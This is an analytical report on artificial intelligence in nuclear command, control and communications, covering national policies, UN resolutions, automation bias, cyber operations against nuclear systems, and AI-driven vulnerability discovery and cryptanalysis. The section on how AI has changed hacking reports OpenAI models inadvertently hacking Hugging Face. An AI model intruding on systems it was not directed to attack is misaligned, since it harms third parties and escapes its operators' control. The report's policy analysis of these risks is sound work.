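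AI still poses a risk to nuclear decisions despite the Pentagon's priorities. Shanahan expects it to play a larger part over the next decade both in those decisions and in the systems that carry information and orders, and to spread through conventional military and intelligence networks. Software that an intelligence agency buys for ordinary analysis could therefore shape what a president hears in a nuclear crisis, even if nobody installs AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems.

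### Russia and the Perimeter system

Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", is the closest thing to an automatic launch system that any state has acknowledged building. The Soviet Union put it into service in the mid-1980s so that its forces could retaliate even if an attack killed the leadership. Most public knowledge of it comes from former Soviet officers and designers, chiefly Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel. Bruce Blair described the system publicly in 1993, and the journalist David Hoffman gave a fuller account in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*.

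According to these accounts, Perimeter combined automation with predelegation. Leaders would activate it in a crisis, giving advance permission to retaliate. A small crew in a deep bunker would then check whether they had lost contact with the military command and whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If both had happened, the crew could launch rockets that would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version, without the crew, but rejected it.

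The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Retired officers have since said that it was improved, but outsiders cannot confirm this. No good public evidence shows that Perimeter now uses modern AI or can fire without people. Russian politicians have invoked the system in public. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to it by its nickname, the "Dead Hand", in an online quarrel with President Trump, who then announced that he was repositioning two nuclear submarines.

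Perimeter might make a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who trusts it can wait out a doubtful missile warning, because retaliation does not depend on the leader surviving. A false missile warning alone would not meet Perimeter's conditions, because its sensors must also detect explosions. But Perimeter could leave the decision to a few isolated officers who know almost nothing except what their sensors show. If a conventional attack cut communications and the sensors then failed or an intruder corrupted them, the officers might have no way to tell that the sensors were wrong.

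Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. It would need to navigate on its own for long periods, but that would not require letting it decide whether to start a nuclear attack.

Russia has no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons, according to the SIPRI study *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025). Western studies of Russian writing on the subject report that Russian experts broadly agree people should stay at the centre of nuclear decisions. In international talks on autonomous weapons, however, Russia has rejected attempts to define how much human involvement is enough.

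### China

China's early-warning system matters more for the risk of war than anything known about its use of AI. According to Su and colleagues, China seems to be building a layered network of satellites and radars, some designed to detect stealth aircraft and low-flying cruise missiles. Joint command posts probably collect and analyse the data. Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of the Chinese missile force, said in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. His statement alone does not establish this, and CSIS doubts that China can do it yet with its few warning satellites.

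Su and colleagues note that nobody has yet directly linked AI to these efforts. But Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into their nuclear command systems. For China and Russia, the public evidence makes this a reasonable suspicion about secret programmes, not an established fact.

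Chinese specialists worry about the same problems as American ones. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar of cyber policy, has warned that opaque AI in nuclear control systems could make officials doubt the systems' output in an emergency. Other Chinese writers fear that better American software for tracking mobile launchers will threaten China's ability to retaliate.

### The six smaller arsenals

Of the other six states, Britain and France have said the most about AI, though not about particular systems. The British defence ministry warned of "machine-speed escalation" in its 2022 AI strategy, and a House of Lords committee concluded in 2023 that AI could threaten second-strike forces. A French military ethics committee, advising on military AI in general, said in January 2025 that chains of responsibility must stay clear whatever functions AI performs.

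India has published the outline of its nuclear command. Only a political council can authorise nuclear use, and an executive council advises it. India has reportedly discussed buying a long-range warning radar from Russia, and it stores some missiles in sealed canisters that allow crews to keep warheads attached. Some analysts see these steps as a move towards launch on warning, despite India's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Official Indian documents hardly discuss AI in nuclear forces, so India's debate on the subject is mostly among retired officers and academics.

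Pakistan has developed missiles with several warheads, partly in response to Indian missile defences that Pakistani analysts describe as using AI. Pakistan has said nothing detailed about AI in its own nuclear command.

North Korea's 2022 nuclear law gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over nuclear weapons. It also provides that if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. This probably means officers have standing orders to retaliate, and nobody outside North Korea has shown that a machine would carry them out.

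Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and outsiders have no reliable information about its nuclear command.

### The promises

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control the use of their nuclear weapons. Only five of them have said so in a statement about AI or new technology, or in one that other governments treat as covering these subjects.

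| State | Main commitment | Concerned with AI? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions; joint statement with China | Yes |
| United Kingdom and France | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, in a 2022 paper with the United States | Yes, by later interpretation |
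| China | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, in the joint statement of 2024 | Yes |
| Pakistan | Endorsed a 2024 international document on military AI that includes human control of nuclear decisions | Yes |
| Russia | Nuclear doctrine reserves the decision for the president | No |
| India | Only the political council may authorise use | No |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un decides, but retaliation is "automatic" if an attack endangers command | No |
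| Israel | None | No |

In a joint statement after meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was China's first such commitment, and it came when the two governments agreed on little else about nuclear weapons. But the statement is not binding, does not define human control, and gives neither side a way to check what the other is doing.

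American law goes slightly further. The annual defence act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This gives officials a standard to meet. A stronger bill, introduced in 2023, would have denied funding for any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, making it illegal to build one, but the bill did not pass during that Congress.

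In February 2023 the Biden administration published a declaration on military AI that called for human control of nuclear decisions, but the version that other governments endorsed later that year left out that call. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, the Trump administration has not rescinded the declaration.

### Votes at the United Nations

*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems. It demands human control and oversight of these systems and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that the systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

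The first vote took place in the Assembly's disarmament committee in November 2025. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives the result as 115 in favour, 8 against and 44 abstentions. A broader resolution on military AI passed the same committee by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. On 1 December 2025 the full Assembly adopted the resolution on NC3 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. No nuclear weapon state voted in favour, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from Singapore's RSIS, so China must have abstained.

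France, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed the resolution's demand for human control after promising such control themselves. Their promise covers actions "critical to" nuclear decisions, and they can judge for themselves which actions those are. The resolution is broader, covering entire systems and asking governments to explain publicly how they apply the rule. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, attributes the resolution's limits to great-power rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

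The Assembly put the subject on its agenda for 2026. In November 2026 Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said his country was promoting an initiative to prevent AI from making decisions about the use of weapons of mass destruction (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). The 2026 vote with 163 states in favour, which is sometimes mentioned in discussions of this topic, was on a separate resolution about autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

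On 4 December 2026, at a UN conference, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report.

### What a human in the loop still leaves to machines

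A president could make every nuclear decision personally and still depend on AI for almost everything they know about the crisis. One program might discard some sensor readings as noise, and another might combine the rest into an estimate that an attack is under way. A language model might then summarise the intelligence and draft three possible responses. People could approve each step without seeing the discarded readings or thinking of a fourth response. Kimball warns of algorithm-generated "menus" that leave out more creative solutions.

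The joint statement by Biden and Xi covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States use better wording because it also covers "informing" the decision. But it does not specify which actions are critical or what a person must do to control them. With a human "on the loop" rather than in it, the system acts unless a person intervenes. Some officials prefer the term "human judgement" because nobody can supervise every moment of a weapon's operation. Su and colleagues find that states have not agreed which of these they mean, or which parts of the nuclear decision process the promise covers.

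In a hypothetical case where software wrongly reports an attack, an officer who can examine the original sensor data might have a 95 per cent chance of catching the error, while one who sees only the software's conclusion might have a 50 per cent chance. Both systems have a human in the loop, but the second officer would miss the error ten times as often (50 per cent of the time compared with 5).

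Automation bias could fall as people gain experience with AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*. This is plausible for routine work, where users learn from mistakes. Nuclear warning officers almost never see a real attack, so their experience would come mainly from peacetime and exercises. Years of correct output under those conditions could make them trust the software more, even in situations it has not handled before.

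### Checking and limiting a state's own systems

In a fail-safe review, a government asks experts to look for flaws in its nuclear weapons and command systems that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022. Reviewers could trace every place where AI affects a warning, test what happens when the AI fails and check that officers can still see the original data. Any state can hold a review without an agreement with other states, and it has a strong reason to, because it would suffer from its own mistaken launch. But software changes constantly, so a review every few years could miss an update made a month later. Secret findings also do little to reassure a rival.

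Some arms control specialists have proposed a moratorium on high-risk AI in NC3. It could allow software for maintenance or translation while excluding language models and other opaque systems from attack assessments and recommendations to leaders. This would reduce the risk of misperception inside NC3, but it would not have prevented the false report about the Chinese ship in 2026, which came through ordinary military intelligence. A moratorium covering every source of information for nuclear decisions would be more useful but much harder to define, because almost any intelligence might reach a president in a crisis.

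A moratorium that rigidly banned opaque models could also block improvements in safety, because AI may help to dismiss a false missile track or find an intruder in a command network. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026), who works at the conservative Heritage Foundation, wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. But he thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Advocates and critics of military AI therefore largely agree about automated launch but disagree about using AI for analysis and advice. One sensible compromise would be to allow language models in peacetime studies, where people have months to find mistakes, and keep them out of live attack assessments.

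Kimball also proposes technical "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions in an advanced command system from leading to nuclear escalation. For example, engineers could prevent software that plans conventional strikes from sending instructions to nuclear forces, or require a new human authorisation before a strike on a site that might hold nuclear weapons. The first measure would guard against accidents and the second against inadvertent use. Neither would stop a leader from deliberately ordering a launch because of false information from AI. A badly designed firebreak might also block a legitimate order, so any firebreak would have to satisfy both halves of the "always-never" standard.

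### Agreements between rivals

A ban on cyber attacks against NC3 would address pressure on retaliatory forces, and it is the only main proposal aimed directly at the hidden exploits that worry Gartzke and Lindsay. It would also reduce the chance that an attack during a conventional war looks like preparation for a nuclear strike. Governments have already given rivals some reason to be careful. The United States has left open a nuclear response to such attacks, as Acton noted, and a 2017 French defence review warned that cyber incidents could cross the nuclear threshold.

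Such a ban would be difficult to enforce. Espionage is hard to tell apart from preparation for an attack, and states are unlikely to give up spying on each other's nuclear forces. Militaries would lose useful wartime targets if the ban covered systems that also serve conventional forces, but excluding those systems would not address the entanglement problem. States might also have to reveal which networks carry nuclear orders. Even so, the ban would give governments another reason to refuse a proposed operation, since discovery would expose a broken promise as well as an intrusion. It might help most between countries that fear escalation more than they value the exploit.

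Giving leaders more time would help with both misperception and crisis instability. Kimball recommends moving away from plans for prompt retaliation and agreeing that the only purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. A second, independent sensor can expose a false alarm, but only if leaders wait for its data. More time helps whether the error comes from AI, a hacker or a faulty chip, so this proposal depends less on predicting how the technology will develop.

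The military objection to waiting is that a state may lose its silo-based missiles. The United States has about 400 such missiles, normally with one warhead each, which together carry about 23 per cent of its 1,770 deployed warheads. If it lost them all, its submarines at sea could still retaliate. China could lose much more by waiting, because its submarines are noisier and it is putting more of its force in silos. Less vulnerable forces would make waiting easier. A 2024 paper from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory proposed mobile American missiles in case AI and better sensors made submarines vulnerable, although a rival might see these missiles as another build-up. Su and colleagues observe that states with plans to launch on warning or under attack seem to be holding on to those plans more firmly.

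### The problem of verification

Inspectors can count missile silos more easily than they can confirm that a computer contains no forbidden AI. Operators could install a new model after the inspectors left. Close inspection would also reveal how a country's nuclear command works, and perhaps how to attack it. Kimball proposes independent audits and regular reports by military officials. These could expose careless practices within a country, but a rival would have little reason to believe audits it could not see.

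This objection applies more strongly to some proposals than to others. A state benefits from making its own warning system safer even if its rival cheats, so it can adopt fail-safe reviews and firebreaks on its own. But a state that stops hacking its rival's NC3 gives up a possible military advantage if the rival continues hacking. A promise not to launch on warning is hard to check, though a state could make it more credible by making visible changes, such as storing warheads away from missiles. Those changes could create a new danger in a crisis if both sides rushed to put the warheads back.

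AI might make some agreements easier to monitor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 roundtable at which experts considered how AI tools could reduce nuclear risks, as well as how to limit the dangers of AI in NC3. The General Assembly's resolution also mentions AI's potential to improve disarmament verification. Image analysis that makes mobile missiles easier to find could also help to check that they remain in their garrisons, although a state that fears a first strike may not want its rival to have that ability.

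## Cyber operations on record and the cyber abilities of current AI

A ban on hacking nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would prohibit something no government has publicly admitted doing. Outsiders learn about cyber operations mainly from unnamed officials, former spies and researchers who study the malware left behind. The best-known operations near nuclear systems hit a factory, a test programme or an office network. No cyber operation is confirmed to have disrupted a working NC3 system.

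| Operation | Target | Reported effect | Evidence | Did it reach NC3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy Wing (Cold War) | Soviet military command | None known; it was a plan | Accounts from Warsaw Pact officials | NC3 was a target, but no use is known |
| Israeli air raid on Syria (2007) | Syrian air defences | Defences failed to stop the bombing of a nuclear site | Press reports | No |
| Stuxnet (discovered 2010) | Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | About 1,000 damaged centrifuges | Strong for the damage, weaker for who ordered it | No, Iran had no nuclear weapons |
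| US effort against North Korean missiles (from 2014) | Missile tests | Possibly some failed launches | Mainly one newspaper investigation | Unknown |
| Intrusions at the US nuclear weapons agency (2020 and 2025) | Office networks | Access for the intruders, no known harm to weapons | The US Energy Department confirmed both | No sign of it |

### Sabotage, plans and espionage

Stuxnet was malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while their operators saw normal readings. The damage is fairly well established, because independent researchers analyzed the code and international inspectors saw Iran removing centrifuges. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially accepted responsibility. Lindsay argues the operation showed that both countries were willing to disrupt nuclear infrastructure and that covert sabotage is hard to carry out from a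 distance. Iran went on enriching uranium and did not respond with military force.

Stuxnet reached the control network of Iran's Natanz enrichment plant even though that network had no direct connection to the internet. Isolating the networks of nuclear forces can likewise fail against a patient and well-funded attacker. Stuxnet also spread to computers far outside Iran, and Acton worries about this kind of accident when nuclear and conventional networks are linked.

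The North Korean case is much less certain. In 2017 the *New York Times* reported that in 2014 President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on the country's missile programme. Lindsay says only that the United States "may have" done this. Most tests of one missile, the Musudan, failed in 2016, but new missiles often fail without sabotage. In 2017 North Korea successfully tested other missiles, including its first intercontinental ones, so any sabotage did not stop the programme. The news report could itself have given Kim Jong Un a reason to wonder whether his missiles would work in a war.

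Canopy Wing, the closest of these cases to NC3, was an American programme that combined electronic warfare with information operations to weaken Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. Warsaw Pact officials found out about it through espionage, and Lindsay quotes their recollection that it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". Planners were therefore considering attacks on nuclear command long before the current generation of cyber weapons, but the episode does not show that the officials' fear brought them any closer to launching.

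According to Lindsay, Israel reportedly used cyber operations to disable Syrian air defences when its aircraft bombed a nuclear facility in 2007. If the reports are right, the hacking mattered because it helped the bombers get through, as in the combined attacks Futter and Zala describe.

Espionage is far more common than sabotage. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, found intruders in 2020 during a Russian spying campaign that hit many agencies. In 2025, hackers entered some of its systems through a flaw in Microsoft software that groups linked to China were exploiting. The Energy Department said the first intrusion reached only business networks and the second affected very few systems. In November 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a breach at two American intelligence bodies, which one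 source said had not affected classified systems.

These assurances are plausible, since governments keep their most sensitive networks separate from their office networks. But the assurances come from the victims or people close to them, who may not know everything the intruders did. A spy can also learn from an office network who works on a weapon and which companies supply its parts.

### What government audits found

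The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the Pentagon's cyber tests in 2018. Between 2012 and 2017, testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they examined. One two-person team gained access to a system within an hour and full control within a day. In another case, a programme had fixed only one of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier test. Officials nonetheless told GAO they believed their systems were secure, and some dismissed the test results as unrealistic.

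GAO did not name the weapons, so readers cannot tell whether any were nuclear. The tests are still relevant because nuclear forces buy aircraft, submarines and missiles through the same department, often from the same companies. The tests also suggest that the confidence of people working on a weapons programme is poor evidence of its security.

Audits closer to nuclear forces have mostly found gaps in testing and planning. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote that nobody had assessed most nuclear systems from end to end against the most capable attackers. Lindsay recounts that the head of Strategic Command told the Senate that year that he was "very concerned" about a possible cyberattack on nuclear command and on the weapons themselves. In 2022 GAO found that the NNSA still lacked a strategy for managing cyber risks specific to the computing inside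 nuclear weapons. These findings show that the government went years without checking thoroughly, but they don't establish that an outsider could stop a launch.

### Cyber incidents and violence between states

Schneider considers four kinds of research on cyber conflict: large-sample studies, work on cyber operations within conventional wars, wargames and survey experiments. Large-sample studies typically list known cyber incidents between rival states and check whether hacking goes together with more violence. All four kinds of research suggest that cyber operations do not correlate with more violent crises, and that in some cases they may even stabilise a crisis.

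Scholars have offered several explanations for this, and some apply to nuclear command better than others. Lindsay and Gartzke emphasise that most cyber operations have weak or temporary physical effects. But an attack on NC3 that broke nothing could still be dangerous if it left a state unable to retaliate for an hour. Sarah Kreps and Schneider suggest that hacking does not arouse the same emotions as more visible uses of force. That may be true of a hacked bank or power station, but a leader who hears that the country's deterrent is failing could react very differently.

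Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue that exploits are too hard to create and maintain to be convenient tools of coercion. Exploits against NC3 should be even harder to create and maintain, because it is better protected than most targets. But their argument concerns threats, and a state that cannot threaten with an exploit can still save it for a war. Lindsay and Joseph Nye point out that civilian and military systems depend on each other, which gives attackers a reason to hold back. That reason is stronger for a satellite with both civilian and military users than for a network that carries only nuclear orders.

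A larger sample of ordinary cyber incidents would not show how likely an attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is to lead to war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers had 500 independent incidents and that none led to war. They could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of war per incident was below about 0.6 per cent. If only three of the 500 had involved NC3, they could conclude with the same confidence only that the chance of war after such an attack was below about 63 per cent. With no confirmed NC3 cases, they could not use the data to put any upper limit on that chance.

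The public record is also a biased sample. Governments may have avoided NC3 because they expected a dangerous reaction. If so, the lack of escalation on record partly reflects their caution and is a poor guide to what would happen if someone were less careful. The opposite bias is also possible. Governments may have found rivals inside their nuclear networks, removed them and said nothing, in which case the record omits good evidence of restraint.

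### How AI has changed hacking

Until recently, finding a new vulnerability in well-made software took scarce human experts a long time. Anthropic wrote in *Discovering Cryptographic Weaknesses* (July 2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had been able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities autonomously. In early September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI planned a broad release but at first gave only trusted testers access to the model's strongest cyber abilities. The "critical" level in the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework included the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

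Governments and companies expect more attacks as a result. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, warned about attacks using frontier AI. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, gave a similar warning about hospitals, water plants and other critical infrastructure, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell both the AI models and the defences against them, but the intelligence agencies, which sell neither, broadly agree with the companies.

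The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026, and that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner. The target was an ordinary commercial network, but Acton had already warned that a government might blame its opponent for an intrusion by someone else. The intruder could now be software that nobody had told to attack. A company could probably explain such a mistake in peacetime, but in a war the victim might not believe the explanation or might not get it in time.

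AI could also spread hacking skills to weaker states. Gartzke and Lindsay assumed that the strong state in a crisis would have the secret exploit. If models do much of the expert work, a small nuclear power might find flaws in a larger rival's conventional or shared networks that it could not have found before. Lindsay judged in 2019 that most nuclear-armed states already had some ability to penetrate NC3, but he stressed that remote access and covert control were difficult to gain. AI reduces the shortage of technical skill more than it reduces the need for intelligence about a particular secret system.

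### Code-breaking and the request for a pause

Nuclear command depends on cryptography to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. In its July announcement, Anthropic reported that its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic methods. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital messages. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

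Later findings were more serious. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the American agency that breaks codes and protects the government's own, told operators of "National Security Systems" to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency cited recent discoveries by AI companies that affected some of the cryptography now in use. Its press release does not mention NC3, but under American law National Security Systems include those used to command and control military forces, so the advice should apply to much of it. In a joint statement that day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA judged that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

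Three days later Anthropic (2026) published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The companies said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed, did not affect the official American post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods. They promised stronger safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks, but did not announce a pause in research.

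OpenAI and Anthropic have not said which cryptographic methods their unpublished findings affect. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that outsiders do not know whether the weaknesses only undermine some mathematical assumptions or break the methods completely. Johnson also distinguishes these findings from Anthropic's earlier published papers on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum methods. The NSA has announced no plans to abandon ML-KEM, one of those two methods.

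The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei 2026) likewise reported that the Trump administration had asked the laboratories to pause, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. According to the same article, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed that they plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The NSA pushed back on the reports on 8 December (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but did not say whether it had made the request (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying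 threats*).

Breaking internet encryption would not necessarily allow anyone to forge a nuclear launch order. According to public accounts of American procedures, officers compare the order they receive with sealed codes they already hold. This check does not depend on the mathematics that lets strangers communicate securely online. Supporting systems may be more exposed. The NSA warned that the digital signatures devices use to check that their built-in software is genuine may be impossible to update without replacing the hardware. It also warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. Old messages could reveal how a force operates, including where it tends to hide.

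The news could affect nuclear planning even if nobody has broken a military code. Russian and Chinese officials can read that American companies have found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and that the American government knows the details and is keeping them secret. They cannot tell whether their own systems are safe. A cautious planner might therefore prepare for a crisis in which the United States can read their country's messages. One response would be to replace the codes, which would be harmless. Another would be to give local commanders more authority to launch nuclear weapons, which would be dangerous.

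### AI as a defender

The same abilities help defenders. The companies that signed the August letter wrote that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. Code-breaking research can also strengthen new codes before governments rely on them. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world is now choosing replacements for its old methods. In Green's best case, cryptographers will gain real confidence in the hard mathematical problems behind the new methods, unless AI defeats all of those problems.

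Besides finding and repairing individual flaws, defenders can rule out whole classes of errors through formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program has a certain property and a computer checks the proof. Testing cannot give the same assurance because it can miss errors. Formal verification has traditionally been slow, and experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating system core. AI that writes such proofs could make the method practical for much more software.

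Each proof covers only the property that someone chose to prove. A proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error does not protect against stolen passwords, faulty chips or a dishonest employee. If engineers applied the method to the software that carries warnings or launch orders, it could prevent many of the errors that attackers exploit. It could not have prevented the 1979 false alarm, in which working software displayed test data as a real attack.

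### Ordinary networks and isolated ones

An attacker with a capable AI model has clear advantages on an ordinary network because the network is connected to the internet, much of its software is available to study, and a failed attempt usually has minor consequences. An isolated nuclear system has few outside connections and runs some software outsiders have never seen. Its operators can examine their own code with AI, while the attacker may have to guess at it. A failed attempt could also alert a nuclear-armed state during a crisis. Results on commercial software therefore probably overstate what AI could do against NC3.

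There is no public evidence that an AI system has broken into any state's NC3, and no published test measures how well one could attack a realistic copy. Governments may have run such tests in secret. Public sources also don't show how many nuclear systems depend on the cryptography that the companies found weak.

Nuclear systems are also only partly isolated. Suppliers build the equipment, technicians update it, and some of the satellites and data centres that send it data also serve conventional forces. Modernisation is replacing old hardware with systems that contain more software. These may be easier to repair, but they have more places to look for a flaw. Nuclear operators must also test every change carefully, so they may take months to install a fix even if AI found the vulnerability in an afternoon.

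Lindsay's main remedy is redundancy, with separate sensors, communication links and methods of checking an order. Suppose an attacker has to cut four independent links to block a launch, and AI raises the chance of cutting each one from 10 to 50 per cent. The chance of cutting all four then rises from 0.01 per cent to about 6 per cent. That is a huge relative increase, but no sensible leader would launch a first strike on those odds. The protection shrinks if the links share a component, because one flaw might then disable them all. Lindsay therefore recommends using different kinds of system, although this makes the network more expensive and harder to run.

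AI may also change how long an exploit remains useful. Better defenders will find hidden intruders sooner, which makes it harder to keep an exploit ready for years. But an attacker that can produce new exploits quickly could reveal one and replace it. This would ease the cyber commitment problem and might allow a state to make credible cyber threats instead of relying on a secret advantage. The victim would also learn that repairing one hole is not enough, and a government with a small nuclear arsenal might respond by putting its missiles on higher alert.

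## Recent wars that touched nuclear forces or nuclear-armed rivals

Some recent fighting comes closer to what escalation theorists fear than any recorded cyber operation. In May 2024 Ukraine attacked two radars that would warn Russia of an American nuclear strike. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fired missiles at each other's military bases. Three weeks later Ukraine destroyed Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. None of these attacks led to the use of a nuclear weapon, although existing theories gave reasons to fear that they might.

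### Ukraine's attacks on Russian warning radars

On 22 May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit a radar site at Armavir in southern Russia. Satellite pictures later showed damage to at least one of its two radars, according to *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024). Within days Ukraine also attacked a radar at Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. Pictures showed signs of fire around that site but no damage to the radar.

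A Ukrainian intelligence source said the radars were monitoring Ukrainian forces in the south. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, accepts that this might be partly true of Armavir. Its radar could probably detect American-supplied ballistic missiles flying towards Crimea, though it covered only a small part of the war zone. The Armavir attack may therefore be an example of the entanglement that Acton had warned about. The Orsk attack is harder to explain, because the radar there was too far away to be of any use in the war, so attacking it offered Ukraine no direct military benefit.

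Russia's warning system has some redundancy, so the damage probably did little to weaken it. Acton was more concerned that Russia would expect further attacks, or would believe that Washington had ordered the earlier ones to prepare for a nuclear war. Dmitry Rogozin, a former deputy prime minister, speculated publicly that the United States might have known about the attacks or even directed them. On 3 June Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, warned of an "asymmetrical response" and accused Washington of failing to restrain Ukraine, though American officials had already told Ukraine that they were concerned.

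Russia's published nuclear doctrine allowed for a nuclear response to attacks of this kind. Acton advised taking this threat "seriously rather than literally". He thought a nuclear strike would be disproportionate and therefore unlikely, but that Russia might make nuclear threats or raise its alert level to deter more attacks. Russia's public response was milder than that.

### The attack on Russia's bombers

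Ukraine's security service spent 18 months preparing its attack of 1 June 2025. It smuggled 117 small drones into Russia, hid them in wooden containers on lorries, and released them near airbases through roofs opened by remote control. It targeted five bases, but the explosives meant for one went off on the way.

Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) compared videos of the attack with satellite images and concluded that the attack had destroyed 12 aircraft, damaged two and possibly damaged eight more. The destroyed aircraft were seven Tu-95 bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and a transport aircraft.

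Accounts of AI's role in the attack differ. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, written within days, describes drones that located and struck aircraft on their own, using AI trained to recognise them. Janes, which examined the drones' control software in footage Ukraine released, describes a smaller role for AI. The software could fly a drone along a planned route, and people probably took over near the target, steering it over mobile phone networks. Ukraine's security service said that some drones used AI to continue after losing their signal. AI was therefore most likely a backup against Russian jamming. Ukraine did not need it to find the bombers, which were parked in the open at known bases.

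The attack seemed to meet one of the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's doctrine, an attack on military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. Russia's defence ministry acknowledged that some aircraft had caught fire and said it had repelled the drones elsewhere. Ryabkov urged the United States and Britain to help stop further escalation, and President Putin told President Trump that Russia would respond. In the first days after the attack, CSIS found no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture.

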